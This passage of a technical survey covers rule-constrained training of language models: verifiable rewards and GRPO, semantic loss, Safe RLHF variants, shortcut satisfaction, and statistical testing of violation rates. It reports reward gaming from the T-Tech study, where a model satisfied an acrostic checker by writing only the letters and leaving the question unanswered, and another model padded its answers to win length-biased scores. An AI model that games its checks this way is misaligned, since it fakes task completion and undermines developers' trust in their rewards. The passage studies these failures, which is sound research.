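A program can replace the grader when the rule is precise enough. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguishes rewards that compare an answer with a known solution, rewards that run generated code against tests, and rewards that check constraints such as the format of an answer. Many developers train on them with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

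1. Sample a group of outputs for the same input, often 16.
2. Run the checker on each output.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Make outputs with a positive result more likely and outputs with a negative result less likely.

If 14 of 16 outputs obey the rule, each of those 14 gets an advantage of 0.38 and each violation gets −2.65. If all 16 obey it or all 16 break it, the group provides no training signal.

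*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when the reward is 1 or 0, the expected reward is the probability of success. If success means obeying the rule, this is the satisfaction probability, s. The semantic loss of Xu and colleagues is −ln s. Both methods therefore push s upwards, reward training by maximizing s itself and semantic-loss training by maximizing its logarithm.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the exact relationship. If u = 1 − s is the violation probability, then:

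−ln s = u + u²/2 + u³/3 + …

Maximising the expected reward minimises only the first term, u. In the running example u is 0.54, and the series 0.54 + 0.146 + 0.052 + … sums to the semantic loss, 0.777. When u is 0.01 the loss is 0.01005, so the two objectives are almost the same. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to documents on which the model usually breaks the rule. The table shows how strongly each objective increases a document's satisfaction probability compared with plain expected reward. The GRPO row assumes unlimited samples.

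| Objective | Weight | s = 0.01 | s = 0.46 | s = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| semantic loss | 1/s | 100 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| GRPO | 1/√(s(1 − s)) | 10 | 2.0 | 100 |

The same paper also approximates the logarithm by sampling. The training program averages over only the successful samples instead of dividing by the total number. With N samples, this follows the first N terms of the series. On mathematics problems, the method was up to 20 times as efficient as GRPO when the system could generate many answers and check each one. A developer could use it to train on something close to the semantic loss for a rule that has no manageable circuit.

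The larger practical difference is that a circuit computes the gradient exactly, while a reward gives an estimate that varies from one group of samples to the next. In the running example, the true slope of the satisfaction probability is 0.22 with respect to P's score and 0.05 with respect to Q's. Estimates from groups of 16 samples, with the expected reward subtracted to reduce noise, have standard errors of about 0.03 for P and 0.04 for Q. Q's standard error is nearly as large as its slope, so some groups push Q's score in the wrong direction.

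Rare violations are harder still, because most groups of samples contain none. *ANCORA* (2026) gives the probability that a group of N samples contains at least one success as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of success on each sample. The same formula works for violations. If the model breaks the rule once in 10,000 outputs, only about one in 625 groups of 16 (0.16%) contains a violation. In the other groups, every output gets a perfect reward, so the model learns nothing about the rule from them. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the few violations that appear, but with groups of 16 the average gradient is only about four times that of plain expected reward, far below the factor of 100 in the table. The semantic loss also has a tiny gradient at this violation rate, but every document supplies it, even when no violation is sampled.

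GRPO also changes the KL optimum. Mroueh proves that each round of exact optimisation gives a model whose violation odds are the starting model's divided by e raised to 1/(b√(s(1 − s))), where b is the KL penalty weight and s is the previous round's success rate. This ignores a small constant that prevents division by zero. With b = 0.5 and a starting violation rate of 10%, the first round would reduce the rate to about 0.014%, compared with 1.5% under the plain formula. Mroueh also proves that if the process converges, the final success rate is higher than the starting model's.

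These results assume a model that can represent any set of output probabilities, and they leave out the clipping that normally limits each GRPO update. Real training can end far from the optimum. In Mroueh's experiment with b = 0.1, GRPO raised a small language model's success rate on unseen school mathematics problems from 21% to 37.5%. If every problem had started at 21%, even the plain formula would put failures below 0.02%. But the model started with a success rate of zero on many problems and barely improved on them, because it produced no correct answers to reinforce. The KL penalty clearly did not cause the high failure rate in this experiment.

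### Training language models to follow checkable instructions

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of preferences and verifiable rewards. The team, from the technology company T-Tech, adapted an open language model for more than 200 internal applications. They classified 2,500 faulty responses and found that 37.9% broke an instruction about format, length, tone or similar matters. To train the model on such instructions, they expanded 54 handwritten constraints into 43,000, each with programs to check it, and produced 26,000 training examples.

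The researchers first tried several methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. Each score below is the share of individual instructions the model followed on a Russian version of IFEval, a standard test of checkable instructions.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| original model | 78.6% |
| supervised fine-tuning | 76.5% |
| DPO | 75.0% |
| verifiable reward with a length penalty | 79.4% |
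| verifiable reward with a quality correction | 80.2% |

DPO did not improve instruction-following and made answers about 1.5 times as long. Training with the best reward scored 3.7 points higher than supervised fine-tuning but only 1.6 points higher than the original model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verification, since the best reward also used a learned score.

The learned score was necessary because the model had gamed the checkers, meaning it earned a high reward in a way the developer did not intend. This is called reward gaming or reward hacking. When the reward came only from the checkers, the average reward rose while answers became much shorter. In one case, the instructions required an acrostic of the word "EXAMPLE", and the user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five Americans has them. The model wrote only the seven letters,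 each on its own line, which satisfied the rule but did not answer the question.

To correct this, Tsymboi and colleagues added a comparison with a larger model. An answer gets a bonus of 1 if it passes the checks and its reward-model score exceeds the larger model's average for that prompt. If it passes but its score does not exceed that average, it loses 0.5. An answer that fails the checks gets no bonus.

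When the researchers used the learned reward alone for general conversation, longer answers scored higher, so the model began adding extra questions and answering them. The researchers responded by adding a length penalty and increasing b tenfold. Mroueh, citing earlier work on the Tülu 3 language model, notes that verifiable rewards can also be gamed when the KL penalty is weak. Lowering b therefore reduces the violation rate in theory, but it also gives the model more freedom to exploit whatever the checker misses.

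On the 32-billion-parameter model, each type of reward mainly improved what it measured:

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | Instructions followed (Russian IFEval) | Quality on company tasks |
|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning only | 0.787 | 66.0 |
| plus learned reward for general quality | 0.773 | 70.7 |
| plus corrected verifiable reward | 0.827 | 64.3 |

The researchers eventually trained separate models for following instructions, general quality and using software tools, then merged their parameters. The merged model scored 0.799 on the instruction test, so it lost more than half of the gain from the verifiable reward.

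*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of checker in a single reward. Programs check length, format and keywords, and a language model judges everything else, such as style. The reward is the average of the two scores. The training set had about 22,000 instructions averaging 6.2 constraints each, and GRPO sampled 16 answers per instruction.

Tülu 3's supervised version rose from following every instruction on 68.4% of IFEval prompts to 84.5%, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 59.9% to 75.6%. The full Tülu 3, which started from the same supervised version and trained on about 271,000 preference pairs as well as verifiable rewards, scored 79.7%. Because the data and the rewards both differ, this result does not show that preference pairs are inferior. The best of these models still failed to follow at least one instruction on 15.5% of prompts.

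Before training, Peng and colleagues measured how often a model obeyed every instruction in at least one of 64 attempts. This rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than the rate for a single attempt, so the models could already produce many of the right answers but needed to produce them more often. This fits the KL calculation, in which training shifts probability towards outputs that the starting model can already produce.

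The language-model judge identified the better response only 48.1% of the time in a test on pairs where one response broke a constraint on style or content. Programs alone did so 13.2% of the time. Both figures can fall below 50%, presumably because a checker that gives both responses the same verdict has not identified the better one.

### Limiting the average harm

A weighted sum lets helpfulness compensate for harm. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, then maximises the average reward subject to a limit d on the average cost. During training, the penalty weight rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

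*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, or CS-RLHF, raises two objections to Safe RLHF. First, the standard theory for an adjustable weight guarantees the limit only on average over the training iterations, but a developer deploys a single model. Second, Safe RLHF trains its cost model partly on comparisons, which push one answer towards a higher cost even when both are harmless. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe", so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In one example, the Safe RLHF cost model assigned a cost of 0.80, well into the unsafe range, to an answer that told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith.

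CS-RLHF trains its cost model on the labels alone and keeps the penalty weight fixed. Its main theorem bounds how far the best model under the penalised objective can exceed the cost limit. A model that meets the limit incurs no penalty, so the best model under the penalised objective must score at least as well on that objective as any model that meets the limit. If average rewards lie between 0 and R, the penalty for that best model is at most R, so its average cost can exceed the limit by at most R divided by the weight. With R = 10 and a weight of 1,000, the excess is at most 0.01.

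The guarantee applies only to the exact optimum, which training may not reach. The experiments used a moderate fixed weight and did not calculate R. The paper limits only the expected cost, arguing that limiting the cost of every possible output would make training brittle.

What a limit on average cost guarantees about a rule depends on how the cost is assigned. If a program assigns 1 to every output that violates the rule and 0 to every other output, the average cost is the violation rate, and a limit of 0.001 means at most one violation per thousand outputs. A learned cost between 0 and 1 is harder to interpret. An average of 0.05 guarantees only that no more than 10% of outputs score 0.5 or higher, and those scores come from a cost model that agreed with human safety judgments about 92% of the time.

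With either kind of cost, a developer still has to check whether the final model meets the limit. HC-RLHF, a related method, does this with a safety test on held-out prompts.

### Choosing between a loss and a reward

For long texts, the exact probability that the model's output satisfies the rule is usually infeasible to compute. A reward is then often the only practical choice, because it requires checking only the texts the model produced. Those texts also include the model's own earlier mistakes, which Srivastava and Aggarwal point out are missing from the correct examples in supervised training.

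The checker can also be a black box, such as a compiler, a set of software tests or a company's existing compliance program. It can supply a reward even if nobody can express its behaviour as a differentiable formula. For goals such as "be helpful", which no program can check, human comparisons of outputs can supply the reward.

For a short rule over a few tags, however, the semantic loss has the advantage. It gives an exact gradient and an exact violation probability for each document, while a reward only indicates whether each sampled output follows the rule.

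Researchers do not appear to have published a controlled comparison of a rule loss and a reward on the same rule, so it is unclear which leaves fewer violations in practice. The semantic-loss experiments by Calanzone and colleagues and the reward experiments by Peng and colleagues used different models, rules and tests. Bortolotti and colleagues held the rules fixed, but they compared the semantic loss with a layer that enforces the rule during prediction. A fair test would train the same starting model with each method, using the same labelled documents and computing budget, and count violations on new documents. The tagging model would be a good first test because its rule is simple enough that the probability of satisfying it can be computed exactly with either method.

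## Why a low rule loss can leave the rule broken

Suppose training has ended with a rule loss close to zero, or an average reward close to 1. The developer runs the rule checker on the outputs that users will see and still finds violations. This can happen because the training figure scores probabilities and users see decisions. The figure also ignores how an output came to obey the rule, averages over many inputs, and comes from the training documents. (A loss with no usable gradient can leave the rule broken too, but then the loss usually stays high and the developer can see the problem.)

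### A low loss and a forbidden decision

Suppose a model has ten tags and a rule that every document must get at least one. For one document, the model gives every tag a probability of 0.49. If the tags are sampled independently, all ten are off with probability 0.51 to the power 10, or about 0.0012, so the semantic loss is also about 0.0012. But thresholding at one half switches every tag off, so the output always breaks the rule. Further training on the rule hardly helps, because the slope of the semantic loss with respect to each tag's score is about 0.0006, compared with 0.51 for cross-entropy on a tag labeled "yes".

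How low does the loss have to be to rule this out? For a rule over n independent yes-or-no outputs, a short proof gives the answer:

1. Thresholding picks the more probable value of each output, so each chosen value has a probability of at least one half.
2. The chosen assignment as a whole therefore has a probability of at least 2^−n.
3. If that assignment breaks the rule, the violation probability is at least 2^−n, and the semantic loss is at least −ln(1 − 2^−n).

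A loss below −ln(1 − 2^−n) therefore proves that the thresholded output obeys the rule. For ten tags the limit is 0.00098, just under the loss in the example. If the model gives every chosen value a probability of at least c, the same argument works with cⁿ in place of 2^−n, and the limit is much easier to reach:

| Outputs in the rule | Limit, any probabilities | Limit, every chosen value at 0.9 or more |
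|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 0.0000000000009 | 0.015 |

The average loss can also bound the share of documents that get a forbidden decision. Each such document has a loss of at least the limit, and no loss is negative, so their share is at most the average loss divided by the limit. With the two tags P and Q and an average loss of 0.01, thresholding breaks the rule on at most 3.5% of the documents. With ten tags, the same average loss gives a useless bound of more than 100%.

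Fuzzy scores can also be high when the output breaks the rule. If P and Q each have a probability of 0.51, Łukasiewicz logic gives "not P or not Q" a truth value of 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98, but thresholding attaches both tags. With a third tag R and the rule "not all three", the output can break the rule even when the score is perfect. If each tag has a probability of 0.6, the three "not" values add up to 1.2, which the logic caps at 1, and thresholding attaches all three tags.

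In QLL, where 0 or less counts as true, suppose "not P" and "not Q" both have the value 0.1, so both are slightly false. The soft "or" with hardness 5 gives

−(1/5) × ln(e^(−0.5) + e^(−0.5)) = −0.039

and the rule counts as true. The safety margin of (ln 2)/k for an "or" of two values becomes (ln n)/k for n values, and the soft "and" never falls below its largest value. For a rule in conjunctive normal form whose longest clause has n parts, a soft score below −(ln n)/k therefore proves that the thresholded output obeys the rule. With k = 5 and clauses of ten parts, that means a score below −0.46. Raising k shrinks the margin, but it also sends almost all of the gradient to one part of each clause. The bound covers neither QLL's numerical "if" nor any input other than the one scored, and a verifier may still find a counterexample close by. Flinkow and colleagues want a general bound because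 evaluating a loss costs far less than running a verifier.

If the rule loss is low but many probabilities are close to one half, the model's decisions may still break the rule. The simplest check is to make decisions on a set of documents exactly as the deployed system will and count the violations, though the count covers only those documents.

Reward-based training has this gap whenever it samples outputs but the deployed system does not. In the ten-tag example, a reward of 1 for every permitted output would average 0.9988. About 98% of groups of 16 samples would contain no violation, so GRPO would have nothing to correct in them. Yet the one forbidden output is the most probable one. A language model has the same problem if training samples tokens and the deployed system always takes the most probable token.

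### Satisfied for the wrong reason

An output can also obey the rule because the model failed to detect the content the rule covers, and the semantic loss encourages this. In the running example, gradient descent lowers P's score four times as much as Q's. The ratio of the two slopes is (1 − p)/(1 − q), which depends only on the probabilities the model gives the two tags, not on whether the document contains personal data.

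Logicians call an "if" statement vacuously true when its first part is false. Suppose 300 of 1,000 documents contain personal data. One model attaches the tag P to 290 of them and publishes none of those 290. Another never attaches P and publishes everything. Both obey the rule on all 1,000 documents, the second only because P is never present. The developer can tell the models apart only by counting how often P is present and comparing the tags with human labels.

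Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from every 6 in the training set and gave the network a rule instead: if an image turned upside down is a 9, then the image is a 6. The network could satisfy the rule by learning to recognise 6s, or by never reading a rotated 6 as a 9, which the researchers call shortcut satisfaction. With the semantic loss, the rule held for 97.0% of the 6s in the test set, but the network recognised none of them. DL2 gave similar results.

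Their remedy gives each way of satisfying the rule its own adjustable weight. For "not P or Q", the loss is

t × (loss for "not P") + (1 − t) × (loss for "Q")

where t is between 0 and 1, and training adjusts t along with the network. While t is strictly between the two ends, both parts receive a gradient. Once the weights settle, the whole formula equals the smaller of the two losses, so it is zero whichever part holds. Nothing in the final loss prefers the intended part. Any improvement has to come from the path that training takes, and that path can change with the set-up.

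*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* repeated the task with a different set-up. The table shows both studies' results for the 6s in the test set. DeepProbLog and DeepStochLog combine neural networks with probabilistic logic programs. The 2026 paper proposes the matrix method, which encodes each rule as a row of a matrix.

| Method | 2024: rotated image not read as 9 | 2024: image read as 6 | 2026: rotated image not read as 9 | 2026: image read as 6 |
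|---|---|---|---|---|
| semantic loss | 97.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 91.3% | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Logic Tensor Network | not tested | not tested | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepProbLog | 78.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| adjustable weights | 49.7% | 97.7% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepStochLog | not tested | not tested | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| matrix method | not tested | not tested | 77.7% | 92.3% |

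The adjustable weights worked in the study that introduced them but failed completely in the retest. The matrix method did well when the 6s were hidden, but when the 9s were hidden instead, it recognised only 65.6% of them, compared with 96.2% for DeepStochLog. The retest was also easier than most real problems because every training example included an unlabelled image of the missing digit, so the 6s could be identified without labels. An office with unlabelled documents, by contrast, would not know which ones contain personal data.

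According to the paper, the matrix method succeeds partly because it gives every network output its own logical statement. This feature alone is not enough, as the paper acknowledges. NeurASP, a system that links a network to a logic solver, has it too but recognised none of the 6s.

### Correct answers from wrong concepts

The car that mistook pedestrians for red lights was using a reasoning shortcut. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) formally defines a reasoning shortcut as a predictor that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training labels but does not match the true distribution of the concepts behind them.

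A small task called MNIST-Half shows how this happens. The network sees pairs of handwritten digits, labelled only with their sum, and the training set contains four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The labels fix the readings of 0 and 1. If the network uses only the digits 0 to 4, they leave three possible readings of the others:

| Image of 2 read as | Image of 3 read as | Image of 4 read as | Sum for 2 + 3 | Sum for 2 + 4 |
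|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

The loss cannot distinguish these readings. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 to the training set would leave only the correct one, and so would a single labelled image of a 2. The 2026 retest also measured how many digits each method read correctly as the researchers added sums:

| Training sums | NeurASP | Matrix method | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Network |
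|---|---|---|---|---|
| original four | 41.1% | 41.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| plus 0 + 2 | 97.4% | 68.3% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| plus 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 99.3% | 99.5% | 27.1% | 19.1% |

Images of 0 and 1 make up about 41% of the test digits, so a network would get the first two scores by reading those correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly, as the shortcut predicts. A network could score 19.1% by reading every image as the same digit, but it would then get some of the training sums wrong, so those scores look more like failed training than a reasoning shortcut. Removing the ambiguity from the rules was not enough for the semantic loss or the Logic Tensor Network to learn the digits.

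Before training, a developer can look for shortcuts by searching for a different matching of network outputs to concepts that still satisfies all the rules. For "if P then not Q", swapping the two tags gives such a matching. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* proves that deciding whether a set of rules has no alternative matchings is coNP-complete. A program can quickly confirm an alternative once it is found, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists. The proof turns any logical formula into a set of rules whose alternative matchings correspond to the formula's satisfying assignments. A solver may still cope well with rules of moderate size.

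Where the rules allow several readings of the concepts, the remaining remedy is to label some of the concepts. Van Krieken and colleagues suggest using the network's uncertainty to choose which ones. If the network spreads its probability over all the readings that fit the data, its uncertainty shows which concepts need labels. But if it puts nearly all its probability on one wrong reading, neither its uncertainty nor the accuracy of its final answers on the training data reveals the mistake.

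Reward-based training has the same gap when the checker reads only the tags, so the developer still has to score the tags against human labels. A learned reward could favour correct tags if the people who judged the outputs had read the documents carefully, but the model may then exploit the reward in other ways.

### Good on average, broken for some

Suppose a Logic Tensor Network scores "for all documents, if P then not Q" on 1,000 documents. The rule is completely false for one document and completely true for the other 999. With the exponent m = 2, the score is

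1 − √(1/1000) = 0.968

The score would also be 0.968 if every document had a truth value of 0.968, and the rule might then hold for all of them.

With m = 8 the score falls to 0.58. A developer can also use the formula to calculate what score would prove that every truth value is above 0.5. With m = 2, the score must exceed 0.984 for 1,000 documents, because a single truth value of 0.5 or less would keep it at or below that level. For a million documents, it must exceed 0.9995. The simplest test is to sort the documents by their individual losses and read those with the highest. If they share a source or a format, the average has hidden a group for which the rule regularly fails.

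Training can target each input separately. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) minimise the average task loss subject to a limit on a second loss at every input, except for a set of inputs with total probability zero. As in the earlier work by Hounie and colleagues, each training example has its own weight, here called a multiplier, which grows while the example's loss exceeds the limit. A low loss on easy documents therefore cannot compensate for a high loss on a hard one.

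The training program sees only a sample, so the paper asks what a learner can promise about the whole distribution. A problem is learnable in its sense if, given enough examples, some training method has a high probability of returning a model that satisfies two conditions:

- Its average task loss is within a small error, ε, of the best that any model in the class can reach while obeying the limit everywhere.
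- It obeys the limit on inputs with a total probability of at least 1 − ε.

The second condition is weaker than the original requirement. During training, every input must obey the limit, but for new inputs the guarantee is only a low violation rate.

In ordinary learning theory, a problem is learnable if, with enough data, the average training loss is close to the true average for every model in the class at once. This condition is called uniform convergence. Boero and colleagues use a one-number example to show that it is not enough when a constraint must hold for every input. The learner must choose a number θ that minimizes (θ − 1)² without exceeding any x that the distribution can produce. Since x lies between 0 and 1 and can come arbitrarily close to 0, the correct choice is θ = 0. A learner with N examples chooses the smallest x it has seen.

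Uniform convergence holds in this example because the penalty does not depend on x and the sample average of θ − x approaches its true value at the usual rate. But the learner's error depends on how many samples it takes to draw a very small x. The table compares a uniform distribution with one in which the probability of an x below t is e^(−1/t) for small t.

| Smallest x seen | Examples needed, uniform | Examples needed, small values rare |
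|---|---|---|
| about 0.1 | about 10 | about 22,000 |
| about 0.05 | about 20 | about 485 million |

Small values are even rarer under other distributions, so no single learning rate holds for all of them. In the tagging model, θ would correspond to how freely the model publishes, and a very small x to a rare document that calls for great caution.

However, the example does not imply a high violation rate, because a new x falls below the smallest of N earlier ones with a probability of only 1/(N + 1), whatever the distribution. The learner misjudges how much it must give up to comply fully, because its sample lacks the cases that force θ down to 0. Boero and colleagues also prove that if a network obeys the limit on every training example, its violation rate on new inputs is at most the uniform-convergence error for the yes-or-no verdict "obeys the limit".

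They cap the multipliers to remedy the slow learning rate. An optimal multiplier is large where an input matters greatly to the solution but rarely appears in the data. In the example, all the weight falls on the single point x = 0, so the multiplier has no upper bound. With a cap of γ, the theorem gives an error bound that depends only on γ and the ordinary convergence errors, though the result needs further conditions for neural networks.

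The cap also changes the problem, because it is equivalent to letting each example exceed the limit with a penalty of γ per unit. In the one-number example with uniform x, the best θ becomes 2/(2 + γ). With γ = 18, θ is 0.1 and one x in ten breaks the limit, while with γ = 198, one in a hundred does. A cap therefore suits a requirement that a few unusual cases may violate, but is a poor choice for a rule that must never be broken.

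Boero and colleagues tested the method on predicting whether a team of language-model agents would solve a coding problem. Most of the training problems came from the MBPP benchmark, and few came from the HumanEval benchmark. The limit applied to the prediction loss itself. With capped multipliers, accuracy on the HumanEval problems was 10.0% higher than with ordinary training, and accuracy on the MBPP problems was 0.7% lower. Without the cap, almost every test example had a loss below 1.5. This improved the worst cases, but a loss of 1.5 means the model gave the correct answer a probability of only 22%.

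For neural networks, the theorem about training through multipliers guarantees only that at least one of the models that minimise the weighted loss has the promised properties. Training might return one that doesn't.

Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, measured how well a requirement on the average loss holds for individual inputs. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes text in a series of layers. They trained transformers to lower the average loss at each layer. In one experiment on film reviews, they required a reduction of 20% per layer. For individual test reviews, the median reduction was 18%, but the loss fell on only 70.8% of the steps from one layer to the next and did not fall at all on the rest. The paper describes satisfying such constraints for every example as a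 challenging open problem.

Reward-based training can also leave the rule broken, because it maximises an average over prompts. If the model breaks the rule on every document from one small department and nowhere else, the average reward can still be 0.999. Per-input multipliers could be used here too, but small groups of samples usually miss rare violations.

### Inputs outside the training set

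A model can have zero rule loss on every training document and still break the rule on a new one. In the extreme case, a program that stored the training documents, tagged them perfectly, and attached both P and Q to everything else would have zero rule loss during training but break the rule on every new document.

In principle, learning theory can limit how often a model that followed the rule on every training document will break it on new ones, but this takes a very large training set. If a model's violation rate is at least 0.1%, the chance that it shows no violations on N independent documents is at most 0.999 to the power N. Training selects one model out of many, so the bound multiplies this chance by the number of models it could have selected. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can take 2 to the power 32 million forms, so the developer would need about 22 billion training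 documents to bring the product below 5%. Real networks usually do far better on new data than such a bound suggests, but a guarantee from the training loss alone would have to rest on it. Testing the trained model on documents not used in training involves only one model, which is why 3,000 documents were enough for the same claim earlier.

A rule loss that is much higher on held-out documents than on training documents indicates this gap. Li and colleagues saw similar overfitting when they trained networks to predict the shortest distance between points in a small graph. The rules were that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and that a detour through a third point is never shorter. With earlier methods, the prediction error on the training graphs fell almost to zero. On new graphs, the rules held in 43.9% of cases without a rule loss, 65.3% with DL2 and 69.0% with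 the adjustable weights, so about a third of cases still broke the rules even with a rule loss.

A held-out sample helps only as long as new inputs come from the same distribution. Suppose a test supports a violation rate of 0.1%, and then 5% of incoming documents arrive in a format the model has never seen. If the model broke the rule on all of those, the overall rate would be 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%. The old test cannot rule this out, because it contains no documents in the new format.

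Li and colleagues studied such a shift by training a network on one collection of handwritten digits, MNIST, and testing it on another, USPS. The table shows how often the rule about upside-down 9s held for images of 6, and how many digits of all kinds the network classified correctly.

| Training | Rule holds, MNIST | Rule holds, USPS | Digits correct, MNIST | Digits correct, USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
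| no rule loss | 27.4% | 81.1% | 89.4% | 75.4% |
| DeepProbLog | 78.0% | 8.8% | 88.0% | 25.6% |
| semantic loss | 97.0% | 98.8% | 85.5% | 48.7% |
| DL2 | 91.3% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 69.9% |
| adjustable weights | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 80.2% |

DeepProbLog mostly satisfied the rule on the original images but almost always broke it on the new ones. The network without a rule loss satisfied the rule much more often on the new images, but only because it less often read an upside-down 6 as a 9. It never recognised a 6 in either collection. Even the adjustable weights, which kept the rule almost perfectly, recognised 75.2% of the new 6s, down from 97.7%. In the 2026 retest, the matrix method fell from 92.3% to 42.4%.

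A training guarantee can extend to shifted inputs only if it allows more error for larger shifts. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues prove that their layer-by-layer requirement still holds on average for a new distribution, up to an extra error proportional to its distance from the old one. Nobody knows that distance before deployment, and if it is large, the requirement can fail altogether without violating the bound.

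Their experiments suggest that the requirement can still make a model more robust to noise. When the researchers added heavy noise to the film reviews, a model without the requirement classified 65% of them correctly, while one required to halve the loss at each layer classified more than 75% correctly. These figures measure accuracy, not how often the layers met the requirement. Some training runs ended without meeting it even on average. One such run, on a video task, had a reconstruction error of about 131, compared with 19 for ordinary training. The researchers attribute this to poor convergence and recommend checking at the end of training that the model meets its constraints.

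Reward-based training has the same limits, since its prompts are also a sample from some distribution. A learned reward adds a further risk, because the reward model is itself a network and may score unfamiliar outputs badly. A program that checks the rule avoids this risk because it is correct on any output. With either training method, the developer can keep running it after deployment to track the violation rate. But for a rule of the form "if P then not Q", the recorded violation rate can fall because the model has become worse at detecting P. If a new document format made the model miss personal data, for example, it would attach P less often, and the developer would need fresh human labels for P to find the missed cases.

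## Testing, attacking and verifying the trained model

Three kinds of check can establish more about a model's outputs on new inputs than the training loss or reward does, whichever way the model was trained. A test runs the model on randomly chosen inputs. An attack searches a region of inputs for one that breaks the rule, and a verifier tries to prove that the region contains no such input.

| Check | Needs | Typical cost | Claim if it finds no violation |
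|---|---|---|---|
| Test | outputs only | one run per input | the violation rate is below a bound, with stated confidence |
| Attack | parameters, for gradients | tens of runs per region | this particular search failed |
| Verification | parameters | seconds to days per region | no input in the region breaks the rule |

An attack finds many violations that a random test misses. But a failed attack puts no limit on how often the model might violate the rule, so it is weaker evidence that the rule holds than a random test that finds no violations.

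### How many clean outputs a claim needs

The bound of 0.1% from 3,000 clean documents is one case of a general formula. If the true violation rate is r, the chance that n independent outputs all obey the rule is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. For 99% confidence, it becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, 300 clean documents support a rate below 1%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million clean documents.

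A test that finds a few violations can still support a bound, but the developer needs more documents. These figures are for 95% confidence, with the number of documents fixed before the test begins:

| Violations found | Bound from 3,000 documents | Documents needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 10 | 0.57% | 17,000 |

Three million runs are practical when a program checks the rule. At ten documents a second, the tagging model would finish in about three and a half days. Checking takes far longer if the developer wants to bound how often the office publishes personal data that the model overlooked, because then a person has to read every document. At a minute each, three million documents would take one reader about 25 years of full-time work.

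The formula also requires the documents to be independent. Three thousand documents filled in from 30 templates are closer to 30 independent tests, which support a bound of only about 10%.

Testing many versions of a model makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 3,000 documents each, and every version has a true violation rate of 0.1%. The chance that at least one version shows no violations is 64%, so a clean result for the best version no longer supports the claim that its rate is below 0.1%. The developer can instead choose a version using other data and test only that one. Alternatively, testing each version on 6,000 documents would reduce its chance of showing no violations to 0.25%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so to 5%.

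### HC-RLHF: a safety test at the end of training

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, attach a test of this kind to reward-based fine-tuning. Like Safe RLHF, their method, HC-RLHF, uses a learned reward and a learned cost. It has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set that training never uses.
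2. Train a candidate model to maximise the reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a limit. The estimate is the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation.
3. Have the candidate answer the safety prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at or below the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

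The pessimism in step 2 leaves the candidate some room to spare in meeting the constraint. It needs this room because training checks the constraint repeatedly on the same prompts, so a candidate can satisfy it there partly by luck. For the bound in step 3, Chittepu and colleagues use Student's t-test, which adds a margin of t × s/√m to the average cost. Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of safety prompts and t depends on the chosen confidence. With 4,000 prompts and 90% confidence, the margin is about 2% of s.

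The theorem caps the probability that the procedure returns a model whose true average cost is above the limit. With 90% confidence in step 3, this probability is at most 10%. Such a model passes only if its upper bound is at or below the limit. The bound is then lower than the true average cost, so it is wrong, which happens at most 10% of the time.

This guarantee is weaker than a 90% chance that a returned model is safe. If a developer's training always produced models slightly above the limit, up to one in ten would pass the test, and every model that passed would be unsafe. The theorem counts "No Solution Found" as a safe result, which is reasonable only if the developer then doesn't use the model or goes back to an older one.

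The theorem also rests on several assumptions:

- **Stationary prompts.** Users must send prompts from the distribution that supplied the safety set. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts could become more common after deployment, or that users could rephrase them to evade detection.
- **A normal average.** The t-test is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution. This is usually a good approximation for thousands of prompts, but it can fail badly when violations are rare.
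- **A trusted cost model.** The test measures learned costs, so it can't detect harm that the cost model misses.

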